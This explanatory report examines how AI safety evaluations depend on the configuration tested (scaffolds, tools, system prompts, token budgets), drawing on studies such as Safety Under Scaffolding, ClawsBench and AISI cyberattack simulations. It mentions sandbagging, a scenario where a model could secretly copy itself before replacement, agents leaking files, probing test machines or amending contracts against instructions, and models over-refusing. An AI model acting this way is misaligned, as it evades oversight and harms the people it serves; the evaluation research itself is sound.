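# Which configurations AI safety evaluations must cover, and when results from a similar model can replace direct testing

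## What is tested and what is deployed

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network or by misleading its users. Developers, government institutes and specialised firms run these tests before and after a model is released, and the results influence whether it goes on sale and under what precautions. But evaluators seldom test exactly what people later use. A test may run without the tools that a product supplies, or end after ten minutes when a customer would let the same task run overnight. The tested model is often an earlier version of the released one. How much a developer or regulator can learn about the product from a result depends on which of these things differ, and by how much.

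### Weights and configuration

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. It consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters for the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights gradually, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. One late checkpoint usually becomes the released model, and developers may replace it with a further-trained version a few months later.

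A model's weights cannot be used without software around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A model's configuration is everything around the weights that affects its behaviour in use. It usually includes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. Many products add tools, such as a search engine or a command line on which the model can run programs. A scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and turns its outputs into actions. It allows a model that only produces text to work through a long task as an agent.

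Configurations also differ in context window and inference budget. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (pieces of words). Inference means running a trained model, and the inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of time or money, that the model may use on one task.

Finally, safeguards block or reduce harmful output. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is also a safeguard, but it changes the model's weights, so every product that uses those weights includes it.

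### One model, three products

The same model weights can be deployed in very different configurations. For example, the developer of Heron, an invented model, sells three products with identical weights: a chat assistant for the public, a programming interface (API) that lets other companies send text to the model from their own software, and a coding agent that writes and repairs programs on a customer's machine.

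| | Chat assistant | Programming interface | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's, with a list of topics to decline | The customer's, or none | The developer's, about software work |
| Tools | Web search | Whatever the customer connects | Command line, file editor, internet access |
| Scaffold | Minimal: one message, one reply | The customer's own | A loop that continues until the task is done |
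| Context window | 30,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens, plus notes from earlier sessions |
| Inference budget | About a minute per reply | The customer decides | Several hours per task |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Classifier on inputs | Classifier on the user's messages, none on the commands that the agent runs |

Before release, the developer tests only the chat assistant. Staff send it 2,000 requests for help breaking into computer networks, and no reply contains working attack code.

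On requests like these, the chat assistant supplies attack code rarely or never. The tests cannot establish "never", because zero failures in 2,000 independent trials still allow, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate of about 0.15% (3 divided by the number of trials, a standard approximation), or one request in 670. This figure also assumes that the public will ask what the staff asked. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test score supports statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but that real-world tasks do not come from a standardised set.

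The test establishes much less about the other two products, because the clean score has several possible causes, and some carry over to those products better than others. If Heron lacks the skill, a bare call through the programming interface will probably come out clean as well, but the coding agent might not, since it can run an attempt, read the error message and try again. If refusal training produced the score, the other products have that training too, because it is part of the weights. But if the developer trained refusals mostly on conversations, nobody knows how well they hold when the input is a folder of source files. If the system prompt kept the replies clean, the result may not hold for customers of the programming interface, who start without that prompt. If the output classifier caught everything, the result may not hold for the coding agent, which has no such classifier.

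*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same concern more generally, warning that a deployment assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once it has more powerful tools, different users or another institutional setting. Testing the model through a direct API call with a fixed answer format does not avoid this problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that such a call is itself a context, and a model whose training rewarded safe behaviour in that context may behave differently elsewhere.

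Readers of published results often cannot tell which configuration was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models (models that can write out intermediate steps before they answer) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim that omits such settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

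### Can, tends to, and gets through

The developer needs more than one kind of test to find out which explanation of Heron's clean score is right. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators try to draw out its abilities, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do otherwise. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, call the distinction between capability and propensity the most fundamental in the field. Their example is a system that can write malicious code when directly instructed but otherwise does not. A safeguard evaluation measures how well protections withstand attempts to bypass them.

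Each kind of test calls for a different configuration. To measure Heron's capability for network attacks, the evaluators would switch off the classifiers, remove the system prompt, use a version without refusal training if one exists, and give the model a command line and a large budget. Bringing out what a model can do, by prompting, scaffolding, tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), is called elicitation. Most of these changes would spoil a propensity evaluation, which measures how the model behaves under ordinary deployment conditions. Those conditions also change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, describes agents that meet an open-ended set of other agents, where propensity results based on past data can become outdated. A safeguard evaluation is of little use unless it tests the product's actual safeguards,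 switched on and configured as they will be for customers.

In practice, a single test score can reflect both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model gives truthful answers only if it knows the facts and also tends to report them. Grey and Segerie note that a rise in truthfulness may therefore reflect more knowledge rather than more honesty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low persuasion score could easily report that the system lacks the capability. If a later system prompt encouraged manipulation, the score might rise without any change in the weights.

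### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

Suppose the developer now tests the coding agent, and in one run out of fifty it breaks into a practice network. That run shows that Heron's weights can do this in at least one configuration, a question that 2,000 clean conversations could not settle. Barnett and Thiergart describe such a demonstration as conclusive evidence of a capability and as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. By October 2026, Mahran (2026) was calling it a commonplace, in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

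The reason is partly logical. One example is enough to show that some configuration of Heron produces a break-in, but showing that none does would mean testing every configuration, and there are too many to test. Evaluators can narrow the search by starting with the configurations they expect to behave worst. Choosing these takes judgement, because more tools do not always mean worse behaviour. Grey and Segerie, who sort test conditions from minimal to maximal by the tools, context and other resources available to the model, suggest that a model might recommend unsafe code when it cannot run the code to check it.

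A second gap can exist even in a configuration that evaluators tested, because they may not have elicited everything the model can do. An agent that failed a task might have succeeded if they had phrased the task better, allowed more attempts or fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes performance from competence, and a failed test shows only an absence of performance. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out all of a model's capabilities, and they conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability.

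Grey and Segerie write that dangerous-capability evaluations establish upper bounds, which conflicts with that conclusion less than it appears to. In a footnote to their review, they say these evaluations are "about producing upper bounds", which describes an aim, and in their chapter on limitations they accept that no evaluation can prove a capability absent. A capability test under heavy elicitation estimates the upper bound, and the quality of the estimate depends on the effort behind it. A result that shows no dangerous capability is therefore hard to use without an account of that effort.

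How much effort is enough depends on the risk. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart set a demanding but finite standard, which is that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain an advantage from things attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. No such standard exists for a model that pursues harmful ends on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found or do badly on the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

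*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a well-known argument by Righetti that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Evaluators cannot let an amateur build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, so they use an easier stand-in, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. A model that fails the stand-in is unlikely to manage the real task, but a model that passes may still be of little use in a laboratory. This asymmetry is compatible with the earlier one, although it seems to reverse it. A positive result proves the behaviour that the evaluators observed, but they need a separate argument to show that it would lead to harm in the world. Righetti's reassurance about a model that fails is sound only if the evaluators tried hard enough, in the right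 configurations, to make it pass.

### Other configurations, other models

Suppose the developer tested a June checkpoint of Heron, trained it for another month, and released the July checkpoint. Its test results now have to apply to different weights as well as to different prompts, scaffolds and tool results. Whether these are separate problems depends on what is being studied, and Mahran describes two natural choices. If the object of study is the bare model, then a prompt, a scaffold or a tool result is an input, and only a change of weights makes a different model. If it is the deployed system, a change to any component makes a different system.

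Drawing the line at the weights usefully separates two inferences that people tend to make together. One is from tested configurations to untested configurations of the same weights, such as from June Heron in the chat assistant to June Heron in the coding agent. The coding agent's capabilities are already in the weights or within reach of its tools, so the doubt is whether the tests brought them out. Anyone with access can reduce that doubt directly by running the same weights in the coding agent.

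The other inference goes from one model to another, from June Heron to July Heron. The new weights may contain something that the old ones lacked, and no further testing of the June checkpoint would reveal it. Similar-model evidence is evaluation results from one model used to support a claim about a closely related model. People want such evidence because thorough evaluations take skilled labour and time, while new checkpoints, smaller variants and customers' fine-tuned versions appear all the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that nobody can run thorough evaluations constantly. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer rely, under conditions, on the accepted risk assessment of a comparable model.

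A developer that tested June Heron as a chat assistant and sells July Heron as a coding agent is making both inferences at once. Handling them one at a time, by showing that the two checkpoints behave alike in conversation and then reasoning from conversation to coding, could miss a change in the coding agent. A month of extra training on programming tasks could leave the conversations almost unchanged but make the agent much more capable. A finding that two models are similar in one configuration has the same limits as any other finding from that configuration.

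### Worst-case claims

Most decisions about Heron don't require knowing everything it might do. A company choosing a chat assistant, for example, can rely on an average over typical requests, because it cares about typical behaviour. Decisions about severe harm need a worst-case claim, which states that no configuration within a given range produces behaviour worse than a given level (formally, a claim about a maximum over a set of configurations). For Heron, the claim might be that it cannot break into a network that meets a named security standard, whatever system prompt, tools and scaffold a customer brings to the programming interface, and with up to five million tokens per task.

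What that sentence claims depends on both the range and the level. If the range includes only use through the programming interface, the claim does not cover a thief who copies the weights and removes the refusal training. A narrower range makes the claim easier to support, but the developer then has to keep actual use inside it, for instance by enforcing the token limit.

Developers rely on such claims when deciding whether to release a model, often as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), prescribes in-depth evaluations with elicitation whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The reviewers gave the company 50% on this point because it did not tie its elicitation methods to the effort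 that real attackers might make. Ruling out a capability is a high standard, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests generally could not yet meet it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises companies to treat results as lower bounds, to keep a conservative safety margin above them, and to test without safeguards as well, in order to prepare for the safeguards failing. It is harder to say how wide the margin should be, since a lower bound does not show how far above it the model's true capability lies.

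When a regulator accepts a developer's evidence as a reason to permit a release or waive a duty, it relies on a worst-case claim, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses Righetti's position alongside that of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk sectors do. Miotti and Wasil admit that this would ideally require a full understanding of the system, which is out of reach. Outside evaluators are more constrained than regulators or developers. They may have only a few weeks and access to a single configuration, without the weights or a version free of safeguards, but readers will still be inclined to take "we found no dangerous capability" as a statement about the model rather than the configuration tested.

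## How scaffolds and tools change the results

Suppose a customer asks Heron's coding agent to find out why a program crashes and fix it. The scaffold puts the request inside a longer prompt that states the goal, lists the tools and specifies the format for commands. Some scaffolds then have the model split the job into parts and handle each part in a separate call. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the customer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop might repeat two hundred times before the customer gets a reply.

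Testing the bare model skips all of these steps, and each can change the result. Rewriting or splitting a request can remove information the model needs. A tool's output can contain text from strangers, including instructions meant to hijack the agent. Text that would be harmless as a chat reply can delete a folder if the scaffold runs it as a command.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many propensity evaluations work like questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, usually with a short list of possible answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests are poor evidence about agents that run on the same model. Using the tests this way assumes that the answers carry over to real situations in which a scaffold surrounds the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum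 and Young call this assumption scaffold-generalisation, and they doubt it because agents differ from bare models in their inputs, outputs, internal processing and continual interaction with an environment.

Their example of different inputs is an AI model working inside a company that is about to replace it. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will retire its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the agent version, the model sees colleagues' messages about lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, a fire-safety policy, and a file on how to update deployed models. The agent would have to work out for itself that there is a choice to make, whereas the questionnaire spells out the choice.

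A model answers a questionnaire by choosing one of a few prepared answers, whereas an agent builds long sequences of small commands, which can be harmful even if each step looks innocent. An agent also gets feedback after every step and adjusts to it, so an early accident can influence the rest of the run. The scaffold changes the reasoning that comes before an action, because it prompts the model to plan and stores notes for it.

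The most striking experiments that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite measure capability, or what a model can do. One simple scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another raised the share of a model's machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. There is less evidence on how scaffolds affect what a model tends to do, which is what questionnaires are about. Models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same requests as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safety training). In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

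Both authors concede that their case is preliminary and that scaffold generalisation remains an open empirical question. Their argument does not apply to some uses of questionnaires, such as measuring how well a model predicts people's moral judgements. It matters most when a questionnaire finds no problem. If a model answers that it would not copy itself, evaluators may have learned little beyond how it answers that question.

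### The same questions in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested part of this assumption by putting 2,617 questions to six models, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. The models, all in versions from February 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them in the latest version of the paper, dated October 1, 2026. Most of the discarded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had mistakenly been used for the sycophancy questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

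The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful.

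One of the three scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools (a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad). In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the draft answer, which the model may then revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

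| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct call, in percentage points (95% interval) | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | −3.9 to +3.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −15.5 to +0.9 |

Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points within which he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to the direct call. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fell within it. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions, a loss of about 7 points. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested, and Gringras had also used it to build the test software. When it is excluded, map-reduce still does worse than the direct call, but by 5.6 points.

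The two null results are averages over benchmarks whose scores moved in opposite directions. When Gringras analyzed each benchmark separately, only four of the twelve comparisons met the margin. The multi-agent critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer.

Models also reacted differently to the same scaffold. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Predicting Llama's change from Opus's would therefore have gotten the direction wrong. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points, so it would not have revealed either change.

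The scaffolds were also much more limited than a commercial agent. ReAct called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs. The other runs were single calls with a longer prompt. No model had an internet connection or files it could damage, and on three of the four benchmarks the final output was still a choice from a list. The experiment therefore varied inputs and internal processing, two of the four differences that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe, but barely varied the other two. Its null results are good evidence that light scaffolding leaves average answers to such questions unchanged, but they provide little evidence about an agent with a command line.

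### How much of the loss came from answer format

Part of the map-reduce loss comes from the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model tends to leave out the answer options when it splits a question into sub-questions. The worker calls then handle it as an open-ended question, and only the final call receives the options again. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which had options in the original input. At each position in the chain of worker calls, at most five inputs included the options.

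Gringras then reran 200 questions on five models with the options restored to every call. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. These shares are uncertain, and for GPT-5.2 the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. Restoring the options also meant adding an instruction to consider them, so he concludes that the loss cannot be divided between format and worse reasoning.

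In his earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he was more confident, writing that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The latest version no longer supports that claim. Some numbers have also changed a great deal. The models' score on the multiple-choice form of BBQ was 83.0% in the earlier account and is now 94.3%.

Gringras also ran a separate experiment on format, in which five models answered 220 questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, BBQ scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, and TruthfulQA scores rose from 79.3% to 85.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so the gaps reflect the scoring method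 as well as the question format.

These figures make the map-reduce result harder to explain. If models look safer without options, removing the options should have helped. It may not have helped because the final call still has to choose an option, using notes from calls that never saw the list, but the experiments do not show whether this is the cause.

Scoring can also mislead when a scaffold makes answers longer. An earlier version of the analysis in *Safety Under Scaffolding* detected refusals by keywords, a method that can misclassify a long refusal as partial compliance. Keyword detection would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings.

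Heron's coding agent isn't given answer options, but its scaffold could drop other information in the same way. A customer might write "repair the billing program, and don't touch the live database". If the scaffold splits the job into several model calls and includes the warning only in the first, the call that writes the database commands won't contain it. If the agent then changes the live database, a test that checks only the customer's message and the final report won't show why.

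### Separating the scaffold from the extra computation

Scaffolds usually add calls, reasoning and tool output, so a change in score may come from the extra inference instead of the scaffold's structure. For safety questions, the best check on this is a comparison in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which three calls each received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, the same number as a single direct call. On open questions, it gave 837, against 843 for the single call.

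In a second comparison, Gringras kept a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of the instructions. With neutral wording, BBQ accuracy moved by less than 4 points in all six models. With instructions to review aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, replying "unknown" to 31.6% of questions whose passage contains the answer, up from 9.4%. On TruthfulQA, an aggressive review for misconceptions instead improved every model's score, Llama 4's by 18.7 points.

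On BBQ, the wording lowered scores and the number of calls had little effect. This does not hold everywhere, since Llama 4 gained about 10 points on TruthfulQA from the neutral chain alone. Gringras also presents this comparison as descriptive, without the statistical tests he had registered for it.

The effects on capability are larger and harder to separate. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted 139 questions, at two levels of difficulty, three times. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, gives the model separate roles for planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing progress. The third has the model write a complete plan and then execute it.

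Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those runs as wrong answers narrows the gap from 28 points to 14. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the scaffolds.

On the harder questions, Opus was the most sensitive to scaffold choice of the three Anthropic models after Starace excluded the faulty runs, contrary to his prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. No single scaffold suited every model. Planning first and then executing gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best score on the harder questions (86%) but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst on the easier ones (23%).

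More computation does not seem to explain the gains. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while Planner-Actor-Rater averaged 8.8 calls and 3,100 tokens. But Starace did not hold token use constant, and he compared only output tokens because providers count input tokens differently. The ReAct runs also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and they had no text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of the loop and the tools.

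In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) raised an agent's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by changing a single instruction. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive visual puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The basic agent was told to continue until the task was done, while the altered version was told to stop and report whenever something was unclear. Nobody read these reports, and a script just told the agent to carry on and reminded it of the goal. Average scores still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Scores also rose in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but hardly changed on practical command-line tasks.

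The altered agent used more tokens, and Rodionov says he cannot separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional inference. A further change is easier to interpret. The agent already had instructions on when to restart a lost game, but when Rodionov had a script do the restarting, the agent recovered roughly 34% to 60% of its deficit against a scaffold built for the benchmark. The script supplied no new facts about the games. An agent can have the right information in its prompt and still use it badly, so a poor score in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

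### Task success and unsafe actions

The experiments above gave models little to damage. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, where an agent can forward a confidential file to a stranger or delete protected emails. Of its 44 tasks, 20 measure ordinary office work and 24 test whether the agent can be led into doing harm. A program compares the databases before and after each run, so the score depends on the agent's actions rather than its description of them.

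One study varied two parts of the scaffold: "skills", which are files that explain the commands of each service, and a "meta prompt", which lists five rules about safety (such as never leaking confidential information) and five about careful work. All six models ran on OpenClaw, a framework that works with models from any provider. With neither part, the agents completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 0–4% of the safety runs. With both, they completed 39–63% of the tasks and took unsafe actions in 7–23% of the safety runs.

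| Model, on OpenClaw with skills and meta prompt | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety runs with an unsafe action | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Without skills and rules, the agents had a clean record because they could do so little. Between 39% and 65% of those runs ended within three steps because the agents did not know which commands existed. An evaluator who tested only that configuration could have reported that all six agents were safe. The jump probably overstates the scaffold's effect, since Li and colleagues refined the scaffold on the same tasks they used for scoring. They also designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, so the unsafe-action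 rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

Among the fully equipped agents, task success did not predict the rate of unsafe actions. Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks and Flash-Lite the fewest, but they tied with GLM-5 for the highest rate of unsafe actions. The data are too noisy to rank the models by safety. The 95% interval for the rate of unsafe actions runs from 8% to 40% for Opus and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4, and no difference between two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4's low rate is also partly due to refusals. On OpenClaw, it abandoned 39 runs after reading a notice that authentication was disabled, but on Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it continued after reading the same notice.

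Comparisons within a single model show the scaffold's effect more clearly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either the skills or the rules alone brought task success to roughly 55–60%, and using both added little. Skills also raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the rules generally counteracted the increase. With Flash-Lite on Google's Gemini CLI harness, for example, the rate was 48% with skills alone and 33% with both. The exception was Flash-Lite on OpenClaw, where the rate rose from 18% to 23% when the rules were added. Li and colleagues could estimate the separate effects of skills and rules in only five of their eleven pairings of model and harness.

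The harness also affects the results because it determines which commands run. OpenClaw allows only six specific shell commands without approval. Li and colleagues attribute Flash-Lite's worse conduct on Gemini CLI to the harness's fail-open design, which lets actions proceed when a safety check does not work. But no harness was safer for every model. On Codex, GPT-5.4 made 1,471 calls that probed the test machine, compared with 25 on OpenClaw. Sonnet 4.6 made 377 such calls on OpenClaw and none on Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

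Agents' success rate was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that involved several services than on tasks with a single service, and their rate of unsafe actions was about 10 points higher. The tasks with several services were also more complicated, so wider access to tools may not be the cause.

Scaffolds have large effects when they add or remove something the task depends on, such as answer options or the commands of an unfamiliar service. Strongly worded instructions can also have a large effect. Extra model calls that each include the whole question, with neutral instructions, have changed average safety scores very little. No experiment here compares the capability of different scaffolds at equal inference cost, so the share of capability gains due to structure alone is still unknown.

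The scaffold that raises capability most does not necessarily cause the most unsafe actions. Rates of task success and unsafe actions both start near zero because an agent must know how to act before it can do useful work or harm. Beyond that point, further unsafe actions depend largely on what the instructions tell the agent to check and which commands the harness allows, and a developer can change both without much effect on task success. It is hard to predict whether such a change will increase or reduce unsafe actions. In one ClawsBench task, a legal document prohibited amending any contracts until the client had received notice. Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Code noticed the restriction but changed all five contracts, because it applied a safety rule that told it to reject instructions embedded in documents.

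## Inference budget, context length and length of run

Suppose Heron's coding agent calls the model 200 times to repair a program, and each call includes 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier output. The run has 200 steps and a context of at most 50,000 tokens, but it uses about 10 million tokens in total because the model processes its input again at every call. Another customer could use the same 10 million tokens on a thousand short attempts at one puzzle. An evaluator who matched only the token budget would treat the two uses as the same.

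Evaluators cap a test's inference budget in tokens, steps, hours or dollars, while in use the limit is how much the customer will pay. The provider sets the model's maximum context length, but the scaffold's settings determine how full the context gets before the software deletes or summarises older text. The largest difference is often in run length, which can be minutes in a test and days in use.

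### Why success rises with the budget

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two uses of extra tokens. In one long attempt, an agent can try an approach, read the error and go back. Several separate attempts give it more chances to succeed. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts only help if somebody can tell which one worked, which is easy for a break-in and much harder for medical advice.

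Harder tasks need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. Extrapolating the trend gives billions for a week of work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look the same as failures caused by a lack of skill.

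McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how token budgets affect scores in several fields. Their agents had large budgets, automatic summaries of older context and up to 999 submissions per attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from budgets above the usual 16,000 tokens.

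On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 9.3 points with no feedback on earlier answers and by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. An evaluator who allows only one submission may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from a model in a field where failed attempts are easy to recognise.

Returns diminish in all these settings. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems all kept improving as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain point a long run gained less from additional tokens than fresh, independent attempts would have. Evaluators trying to elicit a model's full capability may therefore need to split a large budget into several long runs.

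A larger inference budget may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench, an offensive hacking benchmark, but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only one benchmark of each kind.

### A simulated network attack at 100 million tokens

AISI's most demanding measurements use *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the network. The agent starts with access to the network. It faces no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results apply to weakly defended networks.

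In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a multi-step cyberattack. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced that month, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, averaging 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap. No model in these tests finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

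McFadyen and colleagues later examined the curves of five models on the same simulation. Three curves were still rising at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve had levelled off, probably because the model had reached the limit of its skill. The curve for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high number of steps.

Results on AISI's shorter hacking tasks also depend on the token budget. About 8% of these tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

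AISI nevertheless uses the lower cap when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons: a constant cap keeps models comparable, and without one the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap is sound for measuring a trend, but a horizon measured at 2.5 million tokens is a poor basis for a worst-case claim about a customer who can use twenty times as many.

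### When a budget is large enough

One way to decide is to measure the slope of the score curve near the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the cap and divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3), which gives the growth per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the curve flat if this growth is below 1 percentage point.

On *The Last Ones*, a single step gained by chance could change whether a curve counts as flat under this rule. With five runs of 32 steps each, one additional step in one run raises the average by 0.6 percentage points. Between 50 million and 100 million tokens, that corresponds to about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a curve counts as flat only if no run advanced at all over that range.

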